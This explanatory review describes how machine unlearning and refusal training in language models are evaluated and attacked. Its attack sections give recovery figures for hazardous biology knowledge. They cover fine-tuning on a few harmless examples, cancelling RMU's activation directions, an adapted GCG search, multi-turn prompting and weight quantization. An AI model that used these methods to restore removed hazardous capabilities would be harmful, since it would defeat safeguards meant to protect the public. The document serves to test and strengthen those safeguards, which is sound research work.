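# Testing whether unlearning and safeguards survive fine-tuning and weight tampering

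## What removal means, and how the NeurIPS 2023 Unlearning Challenge measured it

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen data, knowledge or abilities, without full retraining. The term dates from 2015, and most early work was on complying with privacy law. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a person can ask a company to erase their data, but a model trained on that data may still carry traces of it. More recently, researchers have turned to unlearning for safety, in particular to remove from large language models knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network.

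It is hard to tell whether unlearning has worked. A language model that gives no useful answer to a question about a dangerous virus may lack the knowledge, or it may still have it in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, without revealing it in its replies. The two cases can look identical to someone who sees only prompts and replies. Refusal training, a standard safeguard, teaches a model to decline harmful requests but does not try to remove the underlying knowledge. A claim of unlearning is stronger because it concerns what the model contains.

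The difference matters most where outsiders can change the model, usually by fine-tuning, which means further training on a comparatively small dataset. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it freely, and so can anyone who steals a closed model's weights. Some companies that keep their weights private sell fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer supplies the data and the company trains a copy of the model on it. In each case, a safeguard has to hold in a model that its developer no longer fully controls.

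The usual test for hazardous knowledge is *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a set of four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cover knowledge that precedes or is closely related to dangerous knowledge, because a public test of the dangerous knowledge itself would be a hazard. Guessing scores about 25% on the biology part, WMDP-Bio. Li and colleagues argued that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed for misuse. They were mainly considering closed models, where the provider can apply unlearning after a customer fine-tunes the model and before anyone uses the result. When outsiders download or steal the weights, they can fine-tune the model after unlearning.

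### How the main methods work

Ordinary training computes a loss, a measure of the model's error on some data, and uses the gradient of the loss to move the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method for language models, moves the weights in the direction that raises the error on the forget set, the material the model is meant to lose. This tends to damage everything else the model can do, so many variants add ordinary training on a retain set, the material the model is meant to keep. Others, such as Negative Preference Optimization, change the loss so that the model stays closer to a reference copy.

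RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, is the method that Li and colleagues published with their benchmark, and *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) still counts it among the most widely used. It works on activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it reads. At one chosen layer, RMU trains the model so that its activations on hazardous text move towards a fixed random vector, which the later layers cannot make sense of. A second term in the loss penalises any change in the activations on harmless text. If h(t) is the new model's activation on a piece of text t, h₀(t) the original model's, u the random direction, and c and α constants, the quantity to minimise is

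average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over hazardous text + α × average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over harmless text.

On the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr-7B, RMU cut the WMDP-Bio score from 63.7% to 31.2%, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. On the larger Yi-34B, the WMDP-Bio score fell from 75.3% to 30.7%. RMU also removed knowledge of introductory virology along with the hazardous kind.

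Li and colleagues recognized that an unlearned model might keep the knowledge but not use it, which such scores would not reveal. They therefore trained probes, small classifiers that predict the right answer from the model's activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. This is better evidence of removal than the quiz score, but it rules out only knowledge that a simple linear classifier can find. RMU scrambles the processing of certain text, and its loss does not reward deleting facts. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) points out that the changes RMU makes to the weights are not interpretable, so nobody can inspect them to check whether the facts are gone.

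### Erasing data and erasing a capability

Unlearning has different goals in privacy and safety. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) propose using "untraining" for erasing the influence of particular examples, as a deletion request requires. They would reserve "unlearning" for erasing a whole concept or behaviour when the forget set contains only samples of it.

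They illustrate the point with shapes. Suppose the forget set holds two circles and a star, and the rest of the training data includes several more circles but fewer stars. A model retrained without those three examples still recognises the two circles, because it learned about circles from the others, but it gets the star wrong. This is a perfect result for privacy, since the three examples have left no trace, but a failure for safety if circles stand for a dangerous skill. For safety, the unlearned model should be compared with one that never saw a circle or a star, but a developer may be unable to list every piece of training data that contributed to a skill.

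Even a complete list might not be enough. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model can rebuild a removed capability by combining harmless knowledge it has kept. For this reason, they regard privacy as the most viable use of unlearning. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) warns policymakers that removing the influence of training data and suppressing a model's outputs are separate goals, and that a method that achieves one may do little for the other.

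The two aims also call for different tests of success. Privacy researchers compare the unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without the forget set. For hazardous knowledge, researchers usually set a target score in advance, such as the 25% expected from random guessing on WMDP-Bio. The NeurIPS 2023 Unlearning Challenge, a public competition, was the most thorough attempt to apply the retrained-model standard.

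### The challenge and its metric

By 2023 researchers were scoring unlearning in ways that nobody could compare. Google Research's *Announcing the first Machine Unlearning Challenge* lists the variety: some papers gave the accuracy on the forgotten examples, others the distance from a retrained model, and others the error rate of membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a given example was in the training data. Google researchers and academic partners organised a contest with a single metric at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It ran from September to November 2023 and drew 1,121 teams. The organisers' report is Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*

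The task simulated people asking for their data to be deleted. The organisers trained a small image classifier to sort photographs of faces into ten age groups, which it did with 96.4% accuracy on new images. The photographs of the people requesting deletion formed the forget set, about 2% of the training set. No person had photographs in both the forget set and the rest of the training set. Teams submitted code without seeing the photographs or the models, and the organisers kept the details of their attacks secret so that nobody could tailor a method to them. An entry had to finish in roughly 20% of the time that retraining would take, since a slower method would have little advantage over retraining.

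Training involves chance. The starting weights and the order of the data vary from run to run, so the same procedure yields slightly different weights each time, and the metric has to compare two populations of models. Let A be the training procedure, D the training data, S the forget set and U the unlearning method. Then A(D∖S) is a retrained model, and U(A(D), S, D) is an unlearned one. Write p(R) for the probability that retraining produces weights in a region R, and q(R) for the probability that unlearning does. The method achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every region R of possible weights,

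p(R) ≤ e^ε · q(R) + δ, and

q(R) ≤ e^ε · p(R) + δ.

For any set of models, retraining and unlearning must produce a model in that set with nearly the same probability. The factor e^ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small additional difference. When ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions of models are identical and the unlearning is exact. The definition is adapted from differential privacy, a mathematical standard that limits how much a computation may reveal about any one person's data. The organisers' version is weaker than the definitions it drew on because it covers one fixed dataset and one fixed forget set, while the earlier definitions had to hold in the worst case.

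Nobody can check every region, so the organisers estimated ε through an attacker who receives a model and has to say whether it is unlearned or retrained. Call it a false positive when the attacker takes an unlearned model for a retrained one, and a false negative when the attacker makes the opposite mistake. If FPR and FNR are the rates of these errors, the definition implies that FPR + e^ε · FNR ≥ 1 − δ, and likewise with the two rates exchanged. Solving for ε gives the estimate:

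ε = max { ln[(1 − δ − FPR) / FNR], ln[(1 − δ − FNR) / FPR] }.

With δ = 0, a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, the two terms are ln(0.9/0.2) ≈ 1.50 and ln(0.8/0.1) = ln 8 ≈ 2.08. The larger is ε, so ε ≈ 2.08. The 8 means that this attacker labels retrained models "retrained" eight times as often as it does unlearned ones. An attacker who flips a coin has both error rates at 0.5, which gives ε = ln 1 = 0 even if the unlearning method erased nothing. The estimate therefore depends on how well the attacker can tell the models apart.

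For this reason the organisers tried many attacks on each forgotten photograph and kept the strongest. They showed the photograph to 512 unlearned and 512 retrained models and recorded each model's confidence in the correct age group. Some attacks used a single threshold, classifying a model as unlearned or retrained by whether its confidence fell above or below it. Others used two thresholds, because some unlearning methods produced confidences that varied less than those of retrained models, and one threshold could not always separate the groups. An attack that made no errors gave an ε of infinity.

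Each photograph then earned points according to its ε, on a scale set out in the NeurIPS Unlearning Competition's *Evaluation for the NeurIPS Machine Unlearning Competition* (2023). An ε below 0.5 earned one point, and each further half unit halved the amount. The attacker with an ε of 2.08 falls in the fifth step, worth 1/16 of a point. The average over the forget set is the forgetting score F, and the final score multiplies it by two measures of utility:

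final score = F × (retain-set accuracy, unlearned ÷ retrained) × (test-set accuracy, unlearned ÷ retrained).

A method with F = 0.4 that kept 95% of the retrained model's accuracy on both sets would end with about 0.36.

### Results

After the contest, the organisers reran seven of the eight highest-ranked entries with more models and compared them with published methods. They could not reproduce the other one. Most entries first damaged the model deliberately, for example by resetting some layers or adding random noise to the weights, and then repaired it by training on the retain set. Several entries beat the published methods, both on forgetting alone and after the adjustment for utility. The comparison somewhat favours the entrants, who had spent weeks improving their results on this score, though the organisers tried to compensate by tuning the published methods on it too.

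The results also cast doubt on the field's most common measure, the "accuracy gap", which is the difference between the unlearned and the retrained model's average accuracy on the forget set. The retrained model classified 85.6% of the forgotten photographs correctly without having seen them, because it had learned about ages from other faces. A method that drove accuracy on these photographs to zero would therefore have failed, and would have made the forgotten people conspicuous. Fine-tuning the original model on the retain set, a simple baseline, left accuracy at 93.6% and did badly on both the accuracy gap and the forgetting score. But several other methods with similar accuracy gaps had very different forgetting scores. An unlearned model can match the retrained model's average accuracy while its confidence on individual photographs still reveals which ones it was trained on.

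The entry with the best forgetting score, which the report calls Sebastian, reset the 99% of weights with the smallest magnitude in most of the network and retrained from there. But the utility adjustment lowered its score more than any other method's.

It is less clear how far the rankings carry over to other tasks. On a second dataset, of handwritten characters, Triantafillou and colleagues found that some leading entries, including Sebastian, still beat the published methods with little or no retuning, but others did not. For one of the top three, they found no workable settings in the range they searched. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 methods on five datasets and two kinds of network, using more than 100,000 unlearned models. The contest's best performer was less reliable in that comparison, while two other entries were among the most consistent methods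 tested. *When unlearning is free* (Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) still used the contest's metric alongside the leading entries.

### Limits of the scoring

The definition applies to a model's weights, but the contest scored only outputs. If the organisers had shown that ε was small for the weights, the guarantee would also have covered fine-tuning, because the definition bounds every way of sorting models into regions, including fine-tuning a model and then testing it. Models have too many weights for such a comparison, so the attackers saw one number per photograph and model. Two populations of models can match on those numbers even when the unlearned models keep enough in their weights to recover the forgotten material quickly. Other researchers had already proposed measuring how fast a model relearns its forget set, or how much information about that set remains in the weights,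 but the contest score included neither measure.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. The contest needed 512 retrained models, even though it used the least demanding version of the test, in which every unlearned model started from the same original. In their later analysis, the organisers found that this shortcut underrated one of the leading entries, although more careful versions agreed on the ranking. The most careful version used 1,024 fresh retrained models for each of 20 repetitions, more than 20,000 in total. That is feasible for a small image classifier, but a large language model trains on trillions of words, and a developer who could retrain it even once without the forget set would not need approximate unlearning.

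The retrained standard has a further weakness for language models, because developers train them in stages and the order of the stages affects the results of unlearning. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, trained models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on the same four datasets in different orders, then applied identical unlearning to each. The results diverged within a few steps, and the models forgot most slowly when the forget set had come last in training. For a simplified linear model, they proved that gradient ascent makes two such versions diverge exponentially, so they cannot both match the same retrained reference. The proof covers only methods that use the forget set alone, so it does not apply to RMU or the contest's leading entries, which also use a retain set.

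Tests of hazardous knowledge in large language models have therefore mostly not used a retrained model. Evaluators compare a single unlearned model's score with a target, such as the 25% expected from random guessing on WMDP-Bio, and then try to recover the knowledge.

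## Attacks on single models that had passed their prompt tests

The argument for testing a model's internals goes back to two studies from 2024. Both took models that seemed to have lost knowledge when questioned normally, and tried to recover it with better prompts and by reading or changing the models' internals. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo et al., 2024) tested a model that was meant to have forgotten Harry Potter. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei et al., 2024) attacked models trained to unlearn hazardous biology, along with a refusal-trained model.

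### Eight tests of the Harry Potter model

Two Microsoft researchers, Eldan and Russinovich (2023), introduced the Harry Potter model in *Who's Harry Potter?* They made it from a chat version of Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta. They replaced about 1,500 distinctive names and expressions in the books with generic ones ("Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy") and recorded the model's next-word predictions on the altered text. They then fine-tuned the model to make similarly generic predictions on the original text. Given the opening "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the finished model continued with "a talking cat and a dragon".

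To measure the result, Eldan and Russinovich devised a score called Familiarity. The model continues 300 passages based on the books, and GPT-4 grades whether each continuation contains details that only someone who knew Harry Potter would supply. The score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, and performance on general benchmarks changed little. They warned that such tests might miss more adversarial ways of extracting the knowledge, and they published the model so that others could try.

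Lynch and colleagues did so. Of the 17 earlier papers they surveyed, only one had tested fine-tuning, and none had tried other languages or jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's training. When they measured Familiarity themselves, the unlearned model scored 77% below the original Llama-2. They then ran eight tests.

The model passed two of the tests. In one, with the prompts translated into Spanish and Russian, it still scored below the original, although Llama-2 was so weak in both languages that the test could not show much. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* reports the opposite, with examples from 2024 in which the model readily gives facts about Dumbledore and Snape when asked in Russian. The other test compared the model with a trivial alternative, which was to instruct Llama-2 to act as if it knew nothing about Harry Potter.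 This lowered Llama-2's Familiarity, but not to the level of the unlearned model.

Other prompts brought some of the knowledge back. Two jailbreaks raised Familiarity modestly, as did putting the first book's opening lines or a summary of the series before the question. The model had also lost knowledge that nobody meant to remove. Familiarity fell in four of five related subjects, including English mythology and the making of the Harry Potter films.

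The largest discrepancy appeared when Lynch and colleagues stopped using Familiarity. A model scores well on that metric by producing words peculiar to the books, and the unlearning method had trained the model to avoid those words. The researchers therefore used GPT-4 to write 1,239 trivia questions. When the models chose between two answers by replying A or B, which requires no Harry Potter vocabulary, most of the gap between them disappeared. When they answered in a sentence, the unlearned model did better than the original. Vocabulary cannot explain this second result, since many of the answers are names from the books. More likely, the method had mainly changed how the model continues a story and had much less effect on how it answers a question.

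Probes also suggested that the knowledge remained. On easy trivia questions, they read the right answer from the unlearned model's activations as accurately as from the original's, and more accurately than the original model itself answered. On harder questions, there was a small gap between the two models. *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024) describes another attack, which alters the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. When asked who Harry Potter's best friends were, an unlearned model answered Sarah and Tom without the attack, and Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger with it.

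In the remaining test, Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned model on excerpts from the first three books, using either 800 sentences (about 1% of the series) or 8,000 (about 10%). The larger set brought Familiarity close to the original Llama-2's level, but the smaller set did not. Llama-2 still scored higher than the unlearned model when both received the same training.

This is the weakest of their results, because the retraining sentences came from the books. The excerpts contained the main characters and much of the vocabulary that raises the Familiarity score, though not all the answers, since Familiarity covers the whole series. Eldan and Russinovich had already noticed that a model with extra training on the books completes even a neutral sentence such as "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione. Some of the recovery may therefore be new learning from the excerpts. The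 trivia and probe results do not have this problem, because they did not require retraining the model.

### RMU, NPO and refusal training under the same attacks

Łucki and colleagues avoided the difficulty by fine-tuning on material that did not contain the answers. They compared three versions of Zephyr-7B. The first was the RMU model that its developers had published. The second was trained with Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), which lowers the probability of unwanted answers, together with ordinary training on a retain set. The third was trained to refuse with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For hazardous questions, the preferred answer was a refusal and the rejected answer was the correct one. They scored all three on WMDP-Bio by taking the option, out of four, to which the model assigned the highest probability,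 so even a model that would have refused in conversation gave an answer.

Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B answered 64.4% of the questions correctly, and RMU brought this down to 29.9%. Łucki and colleagues then fine-tuned the RMU model on ten harmless biology examples from the retain set. Accuracy rose to 61.6%. As a share of what RMU had taken away, that is

(61.6 − 29.9) / (64.4 − 29.9) = 31.7 / 34.5 ≈ 92%.

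WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions, so the model answered about 400 more of them correctly, far more than it could plausibly have learned to answer from ten examples of harmless biology.

Another attack did not change the weights. RMU moves the activations on hazardous text towards a fixed vector, so it pushes them in a consistent direction. Łucki and colleagues estimated this direction at each layer by comparing the original and unlearned models, then cancelled the push while the model was running. Accuracy rose to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's score. An attacker would not always have the original model, but estimating the directions from the unlearned model alone still gave an accuracy of 54.6%.

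The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio, in per cent, for the main tests. The unprotected model scored 64.4%.

| Test | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusal training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questioning | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers (best layer) | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
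| Cancelling directions in the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Computer-optimised text before the question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |

Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning hides knowledge much as refusal training does, and they question whether it offers any practical advantage. In their results, RMU even did worse than refusal training under every attack in the table except reading intermediate layers, while NPO did better under all of them. Fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples restored about 66% of the accuracy that NPO had removed, compared with 80% for DPO. NPO also kept more general knowledge than DPO, scoring 52.1% on MMLU against 49.7%, though both fell well short of RMU's 57.1%.

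NPO's advantage disappeared with 1,000 retain-set examples, which were enough for all three models to recover completely. The comparison also used only one model per method, and the fine-tuning examples were multiple-choice questions for NPO and DPO but plain text for RMU. The ten examples may therefore have helped the NPO and DPO models partly by training them to answer in the test's format.

Methods that are similarly fragile may still work differently. Researchers can often find a single direction in a refusal-trained model's activations that controls whether it refuses. A forum post, *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, looked for such a direction in models made with six unlearning methods and found a clean direction in only one of them.

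A multiple-choice score is also weak evidence of whether an attacker would get usable help. The RMU model picked many more correct options when the best optimised text was placed before the question, but it did not always return to coherent conversation. When it did, its answers were often wrong and overconfident.

### What probes can show

Probes found knowledge remaining in the Harry Potter model but almost none in RMU models. Li and colleagues took the near-chance results from probing their RMU models as a sign that the method does more than mask knowledge superficially, but conceded that RMU, which alters only three layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Łucki and colleagues tried the logit lens, a related technique that converts the activations at each layer into the answer the model would give if it stopped there. For RMU, the best layer reached only 31.8% accuracy.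 Yet they recovered nearly all of the knowledge when they fine-tuned the same model or corrected its activations.

RMU's design explains the contradiction. The facts are stored in the weights, but a probe reads the activations, and RMU fills those with noise before the model can compute an answer. By contrast, the logit lens found the right answer 48.2% of the time in the refusal-trained model, because that model still computes much of the answer before it refuses.

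Arditi and Chughtai (2024) described the noise a few months earlier in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*. They recovered much of the knowledge by cancelling a single direction throughout the model, and suggested that a deeper mechanism made the rest inaccessible. Łucki and colleagues reported 54.2% accuracy with that approach. They recovered the rest by using a separate direction for each layer, so the model still contained that knowledge too.

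A successful probe is therefore much more informative than a failed one. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports that simple probes recovered nearly the original accuracy from unlearned classifiers, so the supposedly forgotten distinctions were still present in the activations. Even a successful probe needs a comparison, because it may learn patterns of its own from the labelled answers it is trained on. Lynch and colleagues ran the same probes on the original Llama-2 for comparison.

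Failed attacks can mislead in the same way as failed probes. Li and colleagues had also tested RMU with GCG, a program that searches for a string of text that makes a model comply. GCG succeeded on the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but on the RMU version the output was still gibberish after 2,500. Łucki and colleagues suspected that RMU's noise was misleading the search. They adapted GCG to allow for the noise, and the adapted version raised accuracy on the smaller Zephyr model from 29.9% to 53.9%.

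### Prompt-based stress tests in 2026

More recent work has tested for hidden knowledge with more demanding prompts. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) asked Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B models the WMDP-Bio questions and then gave them a second try. In one version, they told the model that its first answer was wrong and removed that option. The accuracy of a Llama model unlearned with NPO rose from 24.9% to 70.2%. Much of this rise comes from the extra try, since random guessing would reach 50% over two tries. Accuracy on the second try alone is a better measure. Guessing among the three remaining options would score 33%, while the model unlearned with NPO scored 60% and the one unlearned with RMU scored 37%.

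In another version, Pan and Wang only asked the model to reconsider, which gives no hint about the answer. The NPO model's score still rose to 47.8%, while the RMU model's stayed at 26.8%. They attribute RMU's stability to rigidity and doubt that it reflects deeper erasure. When they told the original Llama model that it was wrong, it almost always changed its answer, but the RMU version did so only 18% of the time. A conversation about hazardous biology also damaged the RMU model's replies on unrelated subjects, and its MMLU score dropped from 55.2% to 23.0%.

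The NPO and gradient ascent models scored only 23% to 30% on MMLU even in ordinary questioning, where guessing gives 25%. Their low scores on hazardous questions were therefore part of a general collapse in answering multiple-choice questions, which a second try partly reversed. This recovery shows that the first score was misleading, but it is weaker evidence about carefully tuned unlearning.

In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) extended WMDP with "boundary" questions, which are harmless but close to the forbidden subject, to detect collateral damage. They also ran three jailbreak methods against each model and reported the highest accuracy any of them achieved, which they call Max-JB. One method was the adapted GCG search from Łucki and colleagues, which needs access to the model's weights to find its attack text. The other two work through conversation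 alone.

Llama-3-8B scored 69.1% on WMDP-Bio before unlearning. Under ordinary questioning afterwards, the methods had similar scores, with RMU at 25.0%, SimNPO (a simplified form of NPO) at 26.1%, and OrthoGrad (designed to spare the retain set) at 27.4%. The worst jailbreak raised RMU's score only to 28.1%, but raised SimNPO's to 60.1% and OrthoGrad's to 62.5%. The conversational attacks mostly failed. The clear exception was Erasure of Language Memory on Zephyr-7B, whose score rose from 26.6% to 54.1% under one of these attacks, and to 55.8% when the researchers just placed ordinary biology questions and answers before the test question.

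RMU's good results came with large drops on other tests. On Llama-3-8B, its MMLU score fell from 60.1% to 40.2%, and its score on the biology boundary questions fell from 100% to 26%. On Zephyr-7B, MMLU barely changed, but the boundary score still fell from 98% to 47%. An AI model wrote the boundary questions, only 100 for each subject, and a human expert checked the cybersecurity set but not the biology set. Even so, it is hard to attribute a drop this large to a few bad questions.

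Max-JB can also understate the worst case. For SimNPO on Zephyr-7B it was 41.4%, lower than the 45.6% the model scored with no attack. Diamant and colleagues describe RMU's erasure as robust, but they tested the same published Zephyr model that Łucki and colleagues had attacked two years earlier. Their GCG search brought its score to 36.4%, while Łucki and colleagues had reached 53.9% with the search that Diamant and colleagues adopted. Diamant and colleagues did not try fine-tuning, which had raised the model's score to 61.6% with ten harmless examples.

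## Controlled experiments: recovering old knowledge or teaching it again

When a model answers hazardous questions after fine-tuning, it may have recovered old knowledge or learned the answers from the fine-tuning. To rule out the second explanation, researchers need either fine-tuning data that cannot contain the answers or a comparison with a model that never knew them. Łucki and colleagues used ten harmless examples, which makes teaching unlikely, but they had no model that had never learned the hazardous material, so they could not measure the effect of those examples alone.

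### Retraining on independent facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, begin by defining removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948. Now imagine a world in which it was 1949, and a model that went through the same training and unlearning there. If unlearning removes the fact, nobody can tell from the finished weights which world a model came from. Let Y be the answer, treated as a random variable, θ the weights after training, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete when

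I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

Here, I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The definition applies only to facts that a model could not infer from its other knowledge.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it with an attack. They take a list of unrelated facts, unlearn all of them, fine-tune the model on four-fifths of them and test it on the rest. If the facts are independent, the training facts contain no information about the test facts, so any answers that come back must still have been in the weights after unlearning. Fine-tuning can bring them back because, if the unlearning method hides every fact in the same way, training that reverses it for some facts may reverse it for all of them.

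Three of the researchers' four datasets cover material that their main model, Llama 3 8B, had learned in pretraining. One lists major events of the 20th century and their years. Another groups the subjects of MMLU into broad categories with little in common. The third uses the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, which the researchers cut from 3,260 questions to 785 to remove overlaps. The fourth, Random Birthdays, pairs invented names with random birth years, which they first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. They ran unlearning on plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, because a method should remove the fact and not just one phrasing of it.

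They tried RMU, gradient ascent combined with training on a retain set, and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. Their main results cover unlearned models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on the retain set. The measure is

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining,

with both accuracies taken on the test facts. For pretrained knowledge the rate was at least 88% for every method. Stronger unlearning, which badly damaged the model's other abilities, often did not prevent the recovery either.

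The recovery rate does not fall to zero when the knowledge is gone, because a model can still guess some answers correctly. Suppose the original model scores 65% on four-choice questions. If unlearning removed all the knowledge, the model would score 25% by guessing, and the recovery rate would be 25/65 ≈ 38%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 57%, which is (57 − 25)/(65 − 25) = 80% of the original accuracy above chance, so most of the knowledge would still be there, but less than the 88% suggests.

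On Random Birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. Guessing alone would give about 25% if the original model answered nearly every question correctly, so these two methods had removed most of the knowledge the attack could otherwise have recovered. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds knowledge superficially, in a way that is easy to reverse. They warn that tests on freshly taught facts may overstate how well a method would work on knowledge from pretraining, the usual source of a model's hazardous knowledge.

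They also ran the attack on a model that had never seen the birthdays. Its best score was 31.2%, not far above chance, so learning some birthdays does little to help a model guess the others. They had no such model for the other three datasets, so the 88% figure depends on how well they kept those facts independent. An earlier version of their paper shows how easily this can go wrong. Its Random Birthdays dataset contained a few duplicate names with different birth years, and the attack seemed to recover the information. When the researchers replaced the duplicates after a reviewer asked about them, most of the recovery disappeared for two of the three methods.

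### Image classifiers with a retrained control

Small image classifiers allow a cleaner control, because researchers can easily retrain them without the forget set. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, then made them unlearn 500 aeroplane pictures. They chose atypical ones, because a retrained classifier recognises ordinary aeroplane pictures even if those pictures were left out of its training.

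Several unlearning methods reduced accuracy on the forgotten pictures to around 50%, close to the retrained model's level. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on only the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten pictures. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100% for several unlearned models but stayed at about 50% for the retrained one. All the models received the same data, so the fine-tuning cannot have taught them to recognise these pictures, and the difference must come from something that unlearning left in the weights. The contrast also appeared when the forget set contained atypical pictures from all ten classes. It was somewhat weaker when the researchers fine-tuned on new pictures instead of the retain set, which suggests that familiar training data is especially effective at restoring accuracy on the forgotten pictures.

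Some methods resisted relearning much better than others, and Siddiqui and colleagues could largely predict which ones from how far unlearning had moved the model's weights. Models whose weights had barely moved relearned almost at once. The researchers designed the two most resistant methods to move the weights a long way. One added random noise to every weight and then repaired the damage, as some entries in the NeurIPS contest had done, and the other rewarded distance directly. Models unlearned with these two methods also had the lowest accuracy on new images.

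For these classifiers, the experiment settles whether fine-tuning recovers old knowledge or teaches it again. Researchers cannot copy it directly for hazardous knowledge, because there is no definite list of training examples to leave out.

### Quantization

Another way to rule out teaching is to change the weights without training. Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest of a small number of values, which take fewer bits to store. Companies and hobbyists routinely use it to reduce the memory a model needs. In its simplest form it uses no data, so it cannot add facts. By Deeb and Roger's definition, the result of a calculation that uses only the weights cannot contain more information about an answer than the weights did, so if rounding brings an answer back, the answer was still in the weights.

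In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether rounding a model's weights restores unlearned knowledge, using models that had unlearned BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. Models unlearned with methods that try to preserve utility retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose. Rounding their weights to 4 bits raised this to 83%, while rounding to 8 bits changed little.

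The table shows how closely each model's continuations of Harry Potter passages matched the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100. The four unlearned models combine gradient ascent or NPO with one of two ways of protecting the retain set, either further training on it or a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions.

| Model | Full precision | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 |
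| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, retain-set training | 0.0 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, prediction penalty | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| NPO, retain-set training | 0.4 | 66.0 |
| NPO, prediction penalty | 12.4 | 70.9 |

The important comparison is with the retrained model, whose score hardly changed after rounding. Rounding therefore does not help a model recite books it has never read.

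Zhang and colleagues explain the effect by the size of the changes. To protect utility, unlearning methods move each weight only slightly, and coarse rounding can cancel the move. With N bits, the distance between neighbouring values is

step = (largest weight, ignoring sign) ÷ 2^(N−1).

If the largest weight is 200, the rounding step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.56 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 5. At 4 bits both values round to 0, which erases the change. At 8 bits they round to about 3.1 and 4.7, so most of the change survives. Zhang and colleagues made larger changes to the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set. This prevented much of the recovery, but one of the resulting models scored almost zero on tests of truthfulness and factual recall.

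Siddiqui and colleagues found that quantizing the image classifiers did not restore their accuracy on the forgotten images, which stayed low until the rounding was so coarse that the classifiers stopped working. They suggest that language models are more vulnerable to quantization because they have many more weights, so unlearning changes each one less. Some of the classifiers that quantization did not restore had regained almost all of their accuracy on the forgotten images after fine-tuning, so a model that passes the quantization test may still fail other tests.

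### The case that the tests are inconclusive

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that many attacks on unlearned models add information to them. They first tested for leakage between questions in TOFU, a popular benchmark about 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about these authors. Its accuracy on other TOFU questions rose significantly, although it had never learned the answers. The questions evidently share patterns that help a model guess. TOFU therefore failed a check that Random Birthdays had passed, and a relearning test on TOFU would count some correct guesses as recovered knowledge.

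Leakage is a less certain explanation for the results on hazardous biology. Feng and colleagues cite an accuracy of 62.4% for an RMU model after fine-tuning on five retain-set examples, but in the original study that figure came from five forget-set examples. Ten retain-set examples gave 61.6%. A model can learn far fewer patterns from ten examples than from the hundreds in the TOFU experiment. A direct check would need a model that never learned the material, such as one whose developers filtered it out of the training data.

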